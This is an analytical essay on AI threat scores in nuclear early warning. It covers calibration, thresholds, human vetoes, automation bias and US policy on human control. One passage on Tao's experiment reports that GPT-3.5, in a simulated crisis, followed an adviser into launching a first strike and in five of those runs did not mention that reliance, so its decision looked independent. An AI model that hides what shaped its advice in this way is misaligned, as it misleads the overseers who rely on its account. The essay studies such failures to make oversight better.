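But the benefit depends on what the technology detects. A satellite that reliably distinguishes missiles from sunlight makes a false alarm less likely and threatens nobody. Software that spots every change in a rival's readiness could make r higher, unless analysts can tell which changes are reactions to their own side's alerts. Software that finds a rival's submarines or mobile launchers might make its owner feel safer, but it would give the rival a reason to fire before losing them.

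Leaders also need time to use better information. Barrett and colleagues estimated that the median yearly risk of a launch on a false alarm would fall from 0.9 per cent to 0.3 per cent if both countries moved their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts to lengthen the missiles' flight times, and each could be sure the other had done so. This reduction would not require changing the sensors or the number of alarms.

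## Separating the probability estimate from the alarm threshold

Engineers can avoid inflated threat scores by not weighting missed attacks more heavily than false alarms during training. They train the model to estimate the probability of an attack as accurately as possible, check its estimates against what happened, and show them to its users. Officials responsible for the consequences then set a separate threshold for each response, such as calling in an analyst or dispersing bombers. This works well where real attacks are common enough to learn from, but only part of the design works for nuclear attack because there are no real examples.

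### Training for accuracy alone

A loss function is strictly proper if a model can get the lowest expected penalty only by stating the true probability. This is easy to show for squared error. If the true probability is p and the model states s, the expected penalty is:

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

The model can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when s equals p. Overstating and understating the threat both raise the penalty.

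The unweighted logarithmic loss is also strictly proper, and it suits rare events better than squared error does. Suppose the true probability of an attack is 0.1 per cent and a model estimates 1 per cent. This tenfold exaggeration raises the expected squared error by only 8 per cent but the expected logarithmic loss by 85 per cent, so training on the logarithmic loss corrects it much more strongly.

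Autor and colleagues recommend training with an unweighted, strictly proper loss and applying the error costs afterwards. This also avoids the weaker learning they found in weighted models. But a proper loss doesn't guarantee good probabilities. The network can still become overconfident, so developers have to check its estimates.

### Checking and correcting the probabilities

The standard way to check a model's probability estimates is a reliability diagram. Developers take events that the model did not train on, group them by estimated probability, and plot the share of real threats in each group against the group's average estimate. The points lie along the diagonal if the model is well calibrated and below it if the model overestimates the threat.

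The average calibration gap, the usual summary of this diagram, can hide large errors about rare events. Liu measured it with ten groups of equal width, so the lowest group covered everything from 0 to 10 per cent. Suppose a model gave every track a 0.5 per cent chance of being an attack when the true rate was one in 100,000. Its gap would be only about 0.005, smaller than any average in Liu's comparison, although it overstated the probability of an attack by a factor of 500. Testing a warning system's calibration requires much narrower groups at the bottom of the scale.

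Developers can correct bad probabilities without retraining the model. If they know what distorted the scores, they can use analytic correction, which means reversing the inflation formula. For example, if half the training events were attacks but only one in 1,000 events in service will be, they divide the model's odds of an attack by 999.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and outcomes of a separate set of events. In a common version, z is the natural logarithm of the odds that the score implies, and the corrected probability is:

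1/(1 + e^(−(az + b)))

If a model's only fault were the inflation caused by a weight of 99, fitting would give a = 1 and b of about −4.6. If the model were also overconfident, a would be below 1. Platt scaling can therefore correct both inflation and overconfidence, while the analytic formula corrects only inflation.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It replaces the scores with observed rates and merges neighbouring groups whose rates are out of order. If three groups of equal size, from lowest score to highest, had attack rates of 1, 3 and 2 per cent, the method would give the first group 1 per cent and the other two 2.5 per cent. It can fit a rising curve of any shape but needs more data than Platt scaling.

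When Liu refitted models trained with SMOTE, both methods cut the average gap to less than half that of models trained on unaltered data, and the refitted models ranked cases about as well. But Liu had to hold back 30 per cent of the training data for the refitting, which would be a large loss for a developer with records of only a few hundred missiles.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, proved that the best option for someone who has only a model's score is to recalibrate it and apply the threshold that the error costs imply. However, recalibration can't separate events that have the same score. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 tracks a 2 per cent probability of being an attack. Half are sun glare with no chance of being an attack, and half are faint launches with a 4 per cent chance. The 2 per cent estimate is calibrated for the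 group but wrong for every track. At a threshold of 3 per cent, the system would ignore all 1,000 tracks when it should raise an alarm for half of them. At a threshold of 10 per cent, the error would make no difference, because even the launches would fall below the threshold.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six language models on 14 hate speech detection datasets. Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other recalibration methods, including newer and more elaborate ones. Methods that used the text itself, such as retraining the model's last layer, improved decisions even more.

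Recalibration also needs correct records of what each event was. *LWCal* (2026) found that Platt scaling and isotonic regression can become unreliable when some of those records are wrong. With 1,200 false tracks for each real missile, labelling one false track in 1,000 as a missile would more than double the apparent number of missiles. Recalibrating on those records would make the probability estimates too high.

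### One probability and several thresholds

Staged thresholds are an old idea in missile warning. In a 1969 paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, Turner suggested sorting warning messages by threat level. A low-level message would put forces on alert, an intermediate one would send bombers into the air, and only the highest could trigger launch on warning. The tolerable rate of false warnings at each level would depend on how much harm responding to one would do.

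Suppose a model gives a track a 2 per cent chance of being part of an attack, and officials have chosen these cost ratios:

| Response | R | Threshold | Respond at 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst reviews the track | 1,000 | 0.1% | Yes |
| Bombers disperse to other airfields | 19 | 5% | No |
| Missiles launch | 1/100 | 99% | No |

In each row, an unnecessary response counts as one unit of cost. The track has a 98 per cent probability of being harmless, so responding has an expected cost of 0.98 units. Failing to review the track has an expected cost of 20 units (0.02 × 1,000), so the analyst should review it. Leaving the bombers where they are has an expected cost of 0.38 units, and holding back the missiles has an expected cost of 0.0002. Both are below 0.98, so the bombers should stay where they are and the missiles should be held back.

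The analyst then checks a radar. If the radar shows something ten times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event, the probability of attack rises to 17 per cent and the bombers should disperse. If a radar that detects 99 per cent of attacks shows nothing, the probability falls to about 0.02 per cent and the analyst can close the case. To reach the launch threshold, the new evidence would have to be almost 5,000 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event.

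With a training weight of 99, the same track would have scored 67 per cent, far above the dispersal threshold, before the analyst looked at the radar.

It should be clear who sets each threshold. The head of a warning centre could reasonably decide how many tracks analysts review, but political leaders should approve the thresholds for steps that a rival would notice. A written threshold of 5 per cent also lets others see and dispute the judgement that R is 19, which they couldn't do if the ratio were hidden in a vendor's loss function.

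### A test in computer security

Network security teams have a similar problem. Their software flags more suspicious activity than analysts can comfortably investigate, and missing an intrusion is usually worse than wasting an analyst's time. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) tested calibrated probabilities with a cost-based threshold on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network records. They assumed that a missed attack was 10 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09.

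They used logistic regression, a simple model, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They recalibrated the first with a form of Platt scaling and the second with isotonic regression. For comparison, they applied thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 to the uncorrected scores. The 0.7 threshold represented analysts who act only on high scores.

| Model | Scores and threshold | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
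|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Uncorrected, 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Uncorrected, 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated, 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Uncorrected, 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Uncorrected, 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated, 0.09 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

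The calibrated design cut the total cost by 83 per cent for logistic regression and 93 per cent for the random forest, compared with the 0.5 threshold. False alarms rose by half or slightly more, which is worthwhile at a cost ratio of 10. Chowdhury and Tanvir report the same pattern for ratios from 5 to 20.

The results support low thresholds more clearly than they support calibration. The study changed both at once, and much of the improvement probably came from replacing a threshold of 0.5, which was much too high for these error costs. It also omitted the obvious comparison with investigating every alert. That policy's total error cost would be one unit per harmless record, so it would have beaten the calibrated logistic regression if the test data contained fewer than 43,256 harmless records. An extra safety rule sent alerts with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 to an analyst, but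 it had no effect because those alerts were already above the threshold of 0.09.

The analysts were simulated and always followed the rule. The test data also included more than 32,000 attacks, far more than any missile-warning centre will ever have.

### Capping the false-alarm rate

Planners who can't agree on R could use the Neyman-Pearson approach, which caps the false-alarm rate and then catches as many attacks as the cap allows. In the invented warning system with a d-prime of 4, a cap of 0.1 per cent puts the threshold at 3.09 on the evidence scale, and the system catches about 82 attacks in 100. At 6,500 events a month, the cap would allow six or seven false alarms a month. Planners don't have to state a cost ratio or a base rate, and engineers can use harmless events alone to test whether the system stays within the cap.

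The cap still implies a cost ratio, R. If one event in 100,000 is an attack, a cap of 0.1 per cent is the best choice only when R is about 1,300. If one event in 100 million is an attack, R would have to be about 1.3 million. Planners who chose the cap to keep analysts' workload manageable might reject both figures.

One reason to accept a strict cap in nuclear warning, according to Turner, is that raising the chance of detection from 95 to 99 per cent may add little to deterrence, because an attacker already has very poor odds of achieving surprise at 95 per cent. This reasoning holds only if the attacker knows the odds, and it doesn't apply to troops who need to take shelter.

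Radar engineers use a version of the cap that adjusts to the surroundings. *Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps* (2026) describes constant false-alarm-rate detection as an extension of the Neyman-Pearson approach to changing clutter (unwanted echoes from sources such as rain or waves). The detector estimates the level of interference and multiplies it by a constant that gives the intended false-alarm rate, so the threshold doubles if the interference doubles. An enemy who jams the radar can therefore push the threshold up, and the false-alarm rate may look normal while real missiles go undetected.

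Neural networks can also meet a cap on false alarms. *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) compared a neural network with a classical detector at a target false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. The network did worse at first, but clearly better after the researchers added more varied training examples, including some with no targets. It still handled weak echoes with disturbed frequencies poorly, and the cap does not limit how many of those it misses.

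Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, let the system leave some cases undecided so that it can cap both error rates among the cases it does classify. In simulations with both caps at 10 per cent and 500 examples of each class for setting the thresholds, their method left 42 per cent of cases undecided when d-prime was 2, but less than 2 per cent when it was 3. A warning centre could send its undecided tracks to analysts.

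### When officials disagree about the base rate or the costs

Software can leave the base rate to officials by reporting only the likelihood ratio, the strength of the sensor evidence. Officials multiply it by the odds of an attack that they believed beforehand. A likelihood ratio of 2,000 means very different things depending on that belief:

| Base rate of attacks | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
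| One in 100 million | 0.002% |
| One in 100,000 | 2% |
| One in 1,000 | 67% |

Reporting a likelihood ratio shows officials how much of an alarming figure comes from the sensors and how much from their own view of the crisis. It also keeps two programs from both counting the same intelligence about rising tension. But the ratio depends on what the sensors would record in a real attack, so it relies on simulated attacks as much as a probability does.

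Cost curves help officials choose between detectors before they have settled R or the base rate. Petty (2025), in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, a presentation of work sponsored by the US Army, explains them with target recognition as an example. If b is the base rate, the horizontal axis is:

x = bR/(bR + 1 − b)

The vertical axis is the expected cost, scaled so that a detector that gets everything wrong scores 1. A detector with a fixed threshold appears as a straight line:

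y = (miss rate × x) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − x))

Suppose detector A misses 20 per cent of attacks and raises an alarm for 0.08 per cent of harmless events, while detector B misses 2 per cent and raises an alarm for 2 per cent. Let R be how many times worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If one event in 100,000 is an attack, A is the better choice when R is below about 10,700, so officials who disagree about whether R is 500 or 5,000 can still agree on A. If the base rate rises to one in 1,000, the break-even value of R falls to about 107, and the same officials should both switch to B.

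In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) describe a related graph, the Brier curve, which shows a model's cost when the threshold is set from the error costs as though the stated probabilities were correct. They compare this curve with the lowest cost the model could reach using the best threshold for the same error costs. The gap between the two curves is the cost of poor calibration. Planners could use it to see, for example, whether bad probabilities matter for dispersing bombers even if they make no difference to analyst reviews.

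### Confirmation by a different kind of sensor

How much a second, physically different sensor helps depends heavily on how independent its errors are from the first sensor's. With fully independent errors, two sensors like the invented one would share only about seven of the 8,100 false alarms each produces. If 1 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms had a cause that also set off the second, they would share about 80 more.

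The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that two apparently independent confirmations can share an error unless analysts fully understand where the uncertainty comes from. Machine learning can add a shared error even when the sensors work on different physical principles. If developers trained a satellite's model and a radar's model on the same simulated attacks, both could make the same mistake.

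The warning centre also has to work out which detections belong to the same event. If it counts two detections of one false signal as two missiles, adding sensors can make an attack look larger. Turner calculated that imperfect matching can raise the rate of false warnings well above what designers would expect from perfect matching.

Confirmation may not be available in time, or at all. The Strategic Command instruction quoted by Hayes gives a type of sensor the best rating, "green", if it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area, so that type may leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes using nuclear-detonation sensors to confirm what infrared satellites have detected. These sensors can show that a missile carried a nuclear warhead only after the warhead explodes, which is too late for launch on warning.

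### Calibration without real attacks

The main objection to this design is the lack of real nuclear attacks to check the probabilities against. Turner recognised this problem in 1969. Analysts who forecast crises can build a track record on conflicts short of general war, but a missile-warning system gets only limited tests, such as other countries' missile trials.

The correction methods fail too. Isotonic regression on an archive with no attacks would give every event a probability of zero. Platt scaling would need simulated attacks, and its probabilities would be only as accurate as the simulation. Rava and Gang's method leaves every case undecided if one class is missing from the data used to set the thresholds.

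Good calibration can fail when conditions change. Rava and Gang's guarantee still holds if attacks become more common, but not if attacks or harmless events start to look different to the sensors. A new missile or satellite could change how they look, and so could an enemy. Turner warned of jamming and of spoofing, in which an enemy creates false signs of an attack. A detector calibrated on ordinary sun glare and test launches could be badly wrong about signals designed to fool it.

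Overstated probabilities are much easier to detect than understated ones. Suppose a system has given each of 500 unrelated events a 2 per cent chance of being an attack. If those estimates were correct, about ten of the events should have been attacks, and the chance of there being none would be about 1 in 24,000. If none was an attack, the system has almost certainly overstated the probabilities. Operators can therefore run this check even when no real attacks have occurred.

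The check is crude. At 6,500 events a month, a year without an attack is enough to reject, with 95 per cent confidence, an average stated probability above about 1 in 26,000. If the true rate were 1 in 100 million, a system could overstate it by a factor of almost 4,000 and still pass. The calculation also requires the events to be unrelated, and 500 tracks from the same patch of glare count as one piece of evidence. The check is still useful because critics of weighted training mainly fear exaggeration, and peacetime records can expose the worst of it.

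Developers can also separate the probability that a track is a missile from the probability that a real missile is part of an attack on the United States. They can calibrate the first because the Space Force learns about five times a month that a track was a real missile. The second depends on the missile's path and on judgements about another government's intentions. Showing the two figures separately would make it harder to mistake the second for a tested result.

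The second figure would be better as a range than as a single number. If reasonable assumptions put the probability of an attack between 0.05 and 3 per cent, the whole range is below a 5 per cent threshold for dispersal, and officials don't need a more precise estimate. An analyst should still review the track, because that takes little effort. If the range is 1 to 20 per cent, it spans the threshold, so the decision depends on untested assumptions and officials should look for other evidence before moving the bombers.

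Separate thresholds for each response are useful even without data from real attacks, because they depend on the harm each response would do. Engineers can still test a cap on false alarms, since harmless events are plentiful, and a second sensor can expose many of the first one's errors. But a stated probability of 2 per cent no longer means that about two in 100 such events have turned out to be attacks. This problem is worst for a launch, because nobody could verify that a system was right to put the probability of a nuclear attack at 99 per cent. Even a very high threshold would therefore not make an automatic launch rule safe.

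## What a human veto can and cannot correct

If no threshold can make an automatic launch rule safe, the system needs a human veto, meaning that no action follows an alarm unless a person accepts it. A reviewer can reject most false alarms if they have evidence that the software lacks and trust that evidence enough to disagree with the software. But they may instead defer to the software, or become so used to false alarms that they dismiss a real one.

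### Two detectors in series

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to people in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms who wait for alerts from an automated system. The theory suits this job because it can measure a person, a machine or the two together on a common scale (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000, *Fuzzy signal detection theory*). The machine is the first detector and the person is the second, and action follows only if the machine raises an alarm and the person accepts it.

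Suppose 100 of 10,000 alarms are real, about the same share as in the invented warning system with R = 1,000. If a reviewer with independent evidence rejects 95 per cent of the false alarms and 5 per cent of the real ones, 95 real alarms and 495 false ones remain. The share that are real rises from 1 per cent to about 16 per cent, which is above a 5 per cent threshold for dispersing bombers but far below a 99 per cent threshold for launch.

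If the reviewer simply accepts the machine's verdict in some cases, most of this benefit disappears:

| Alarms accepted without checking | Real alarms accepted (of 100) | False alarms accepted (of 9,900) | Share of accepted alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 96 | 1,436 | 6% |
| 20% | 96 | 2,376 | 4% |
| 50% | 98 | 5,198 | 1.8% |
| 80% | 99 | 8,019 | 1.2% |

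The first few skipped checks cause the largest relative increase in the false alarms that get past a reviewer. A reviewer who skips one check in ten lets through almost three times as many false alarms as one who checks every alarm, because nearly every unchecked alarm is false.

A diligent reviewer can do just as badly if the evidence is wrong. If 10 per cent of the false alarms come from a source that also misleads the reviewer, such as an out-of-date database that both the software and the reviewer use, the share of real alarms again falls to about 6 per cent.

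### When people defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for it, giving them up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs. They did so 23 per cent of the time.

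That figure measures influence rather than error, because some people changed a wrong answer to a right one. It also includes rounds in which the advice matched the first answer, so people must have switched more often when the advice contradicted them. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most.

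*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested.

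If a warning crew skipped its checks as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, about 7 per cent of the alarms it accepted would be real. At the public's rate, about 4 per cent would be real. These are rough translations between different tasks, but both figures are far better than the 1.2 per cent that would be real if the crew deferred in 80 per cent of cases.

It is unclear how well the cadets represent serving officers. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, the cadets had studied AI as part of their education, and wrong answers had no consequences for them. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", but thought the result showed that training could help.

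Tao's experiment in *AI-nuclear integration* was smaller but more closely resembled nuclear warning. Tao put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had less than two minutes to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but an AI adviser put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

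Among people whose AI adviser had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an adviser. The groups were small, and the percentages imply about 11 people out of 35 and 3 out of 34. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and there was no comparison with a human adviser, who might have been just as persuasive.

Still, the set-up closely resembles the effect an inflated threat score could have. A weight of 99 on missed attacks would turn a true probability of 2 per cent into the same score of 67 per cent. Tao's participants could see all the evidence behind the number, and many still raised their estimates to fit it.

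A third group had seen the AI fail badly in one of the earlier crises, and only 9.1 per cent launched. Training crews on such failures therefore looks promising, as long as the simulations are kept off the live warning system, unlike the one NORAD ran in 1979.

Tao also tested whether a language model would make a better reviewer, using ten runs per condition. With no adviser, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 launched in the last crisis. With an adviser that had previously been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the adviser and explained that the warning data looked dangerous, so an officer reading the explanation would have thought two systems had independently reached the same conclusion. Both models are very old, and newer ones might behave differently.

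More accurate warning software could make crews more likely to defer to it when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people wrongly deferred to an aid more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that had seen its software classify hundreds of tracks correctly would have little reason to expect it to get the next one wrong.

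### When false alarms make people ignore true ones

If 1 per cent of alarms were real, a reviewer who rejected every alarm would be right 99 per cent of the time but would block every warning of a real attack. Researchers call the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones the "cry wolf" effect.

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguished compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't). In simulated drone flights, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found that false alarms mainly weakened compliance, while missed detections mainly weakened reliance. Their later work with Jason McCarley suggested that false alarms could weaken both. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* also notes that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice would help them.

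Wickens and other colleagues found much less of this effect in real air traffic control. They studied alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close, nearly half of which were false. But controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. Controllers can watch the aircraft on their own screens and often see a conflict coming before the alert. They also deal with real conflicts regularly, whereas an officer on nuclear watch may never see a real attack.

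Kahn and colleagues report that distrust was far more common than deference, with both groups rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure probably overstates the distrust. The number of rounds they counted is about what we would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice, even when the advice agreed with the participant. In many of the counted rejections, participants would then have kept a correct first answer.

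The cry-wolf effect matters when engineers set the alarm threshold. In the invented system with R = 1,000, the machine alone catches 80 of 100 attacks and raises about 8,100 false alarms in ten million events. With the diligent reviewer, the system catches 76 attacks and acts on about 400 false alarms. Because the reviewer blocks nearly all false alarms, engineers can set the threshold much lower. At the best threshold, the machine would raise about 79,000 false alarms, and after review the system would catch 90 attacks and act on about 3,900 false alarms. The total cost would fall from about 24,000 units to 14,000, not counting the reviewer's time.

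However, that calculation assumes reviewers stay just as careful with almost ten times as many alarms. If the extra work led them to dismiss more than about 15 per cent of the alarms unread, the system would catch fewer attacks than it did with the higher threshold.

### Attacks that never reach the reviewer

A human veto can't catch an attack that the machine has missed, because the reviewer sees only alarms. It can only increase the number of misses, as when the officer at Pearl Harbor dismissed a correct radar report.

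To catch more attacks, the reviewer would have to be able to raise an alarm when the machine had not. If the reviewer examined every event, and an alarm from either were enough, the two would catch 99 attacks in 100. But the reviewer mistakes 5 per cent of harmless events for attacks, so false alarms would rise to about 500,000. Nobody could examine ten million events anyway. Checking a random sample of the events that triggered no alarm would hardly help, since only about one in 500,000 would be a missed attack.

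People may also stop watching for threats themselves. Automation bias includes errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. The West Point experiment could not measure these errors because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

A human veto has a limited ability to make up for a high alarm threshold. Planners who fear missed attacks need sensitive detection at the first stage, and human reviewers must then use the veto to reject the resulting false alarms.

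### Ways to design the check

Most importantly, a system under a human veto takes no action if the reviewer runs out of time. Some automatic weapons instead allow only an override, so they act unless a person stops them.

Suppose the diligent reviewer finishes checking only 70 per cent of the 10,000 alarms before the deadline. With an override, the system acts on about 97 of the 100 real alarms and about 3,300 false ones, compared with about 67 real and 350 false alarms with a veto. An air-defence crew facing a missile attack might reasonably prefer the override. For a nuclear launch, where a false alarm is probably the worse error, the veto is much safer.

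Under a stricter rule, positive confirmation, a reviewer who accepts an attack warning must cite evidence the software did not use, such as a separate radar track. This should reduce deference to the software, but as with any second sensor, confirmation may come too late.

Another design adds a second reviewer who sees neither the machine's score nor the first reviewer's verdict. The table shows how several versions handle the same 10,000 alarms. In versions with two reviewers, both must accept an alarm.

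| Design | Real alarms accepted (of 100) | False alarms accepted (of 9,900) | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who defers in 80% of cases | 99 | 8,019 | 1.2% |
| Two reviewers, who each defer in 80% of cases | 98 | 6,495 | 1.5% |
| The first defers in 80% of cases, the second sees no score | 94 | 401 | 19% |
| Two reviewers who never defer | 90 | 25 | 78% |

Adding a second reviewer who defers to the score helps very little. Adding one who can't see the score helps more than making a single reviewer perfectly diligent, but it also leads to a few more missed attacks. These figures apply only if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both look at the same misleading satellite image, the second will add much less.

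When staff are scarce, one person could record a judgement before seeing the score. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment did this in every round, so a display that shows the score first might produce more deference than Horowitz and Kahn found. Recording judgements both before and after the score is shown would also let a warning centre measure how often its crews change their minds and whether the changes are improvements.

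Congress is considering something similar for weapons rather than early warning. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would cover systems that use AI to recommend or attack targets. It would require records of target data, the system's logic and the operators' actions. A commander would also have to conduct an independent review before using force against a new set of targets.

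Reviewers also need time to question a warning. The early-warning crew in Colorado has three minutes. If a check took two and a half minutes on average and the times followed the exponential distribution that Barrett and colleagues assume, the crew would fail to finish about 30 per cent of checks. With six minutes, it would fail to finish 9 per cent.

Faster software could provide some of those extra minutes, but commanders may prefer to respond sooner. Higgins (2025) argues in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that governments should use AI to create time for decisions instead of speeding them up. A written rule could reserve the saved time for checking, but a country that fears losing its missiles in their silos would find it harder to adopt one.

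### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Higgins lists Britain and France, but not Russia, among the other nuclear powers that have promised human control of launch decisions.

The United States has also put a version of this into law. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the part of the 2025 defence act which declares that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the law keeps final authorisation under human control.

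The text states a policy but sets no test, penalty or reporting duty. Its wording on human action covers how people carry out a president's decision, not the advice that leads to it. The same section supports using AI to strengthen early warning networks. FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, an overview of the nuclear provisions in the following year's act, mentions no new rule on AI.

Congress may pass a firmer ban. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses in autonomous weapons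 and military AI, which could provide better evidence on how often people catch a machine's mistakes. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the act, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026) show in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

In November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His call was about AI in general and did not create a new rule for nuclear warning.

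A president could keep all of these promises and still act on badly biased advice. Suppose a president would launch only if the probability of an attack were at least 99 per cent, and the warning software had been trained with a weight of 99 on missed attacks. If nobody corrected the scores, the software would report 99 per cent when the true probability was 50 per cent. A human would still make the launch decision using a sensible threshold, but would have an even chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

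Governments also have a reason to break such promises. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) asked British members of Parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries that might help. A threat to use nuclear weapons automatically sometimes seemed more credible than one that left the choice to a person, because a person might lose their nerve. The evidence was inconsistent across the three samples, and the researchers do not recommend such systems. But a leader who believed automatic threats were more credible might want less human control, or at least want a rival to believe there was less.

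### Keating's case against relying on oversight

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, argues that people who want a human in the loop are picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov. The analyst behind the false report on the Chinese ship in 2026 was also a human in the loop. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, told Keating there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question their sources. In Schneider's view, AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from.

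Keating gives two further examples. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, although it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. In the war with Iran, an American strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, probably because of outdated data. Questions remain about the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command system.

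These cases differ in what a veto could have corrected. If the data on the school were out of date, even an attentive reviewer might have approved the strike after checking them. Catching that error requires an independent source. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the software to re-examine its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. On Lavender, Kahn and colleagues think early reports that soldiers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used the system to the confidence levels its commanders chose to accept. If so, the problem was a low threshold for action, which more attentive soldiers would still have applied.

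The ship case is mixed evidence for Keating, who calls it an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias but admits that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used AI. Human review failed when the analyst passed the report on, but worked when officials later checked it.

Other researchers agree with Keating about the problem but are more hopeful that it can be reduced. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* also identifies over-reliance on machines as the main danger. The West Point results suggest that education can reduce this over-reliance, and Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people learn about AI and gain experience with it. Horowitz thinks the danger depends more on whether nuclear states trust their forces to survive a first strike, because those that don't are more likely to hand decisions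 to fast machines.

Experience will probably help most where crews quickly find out whether they were right, as with aircraft and ordinary missile launches. Officers on nuclear watch may learn to trust the software because it has been right about thousands of harmless events, but they will still not know how far to trust it when it reports an attack.
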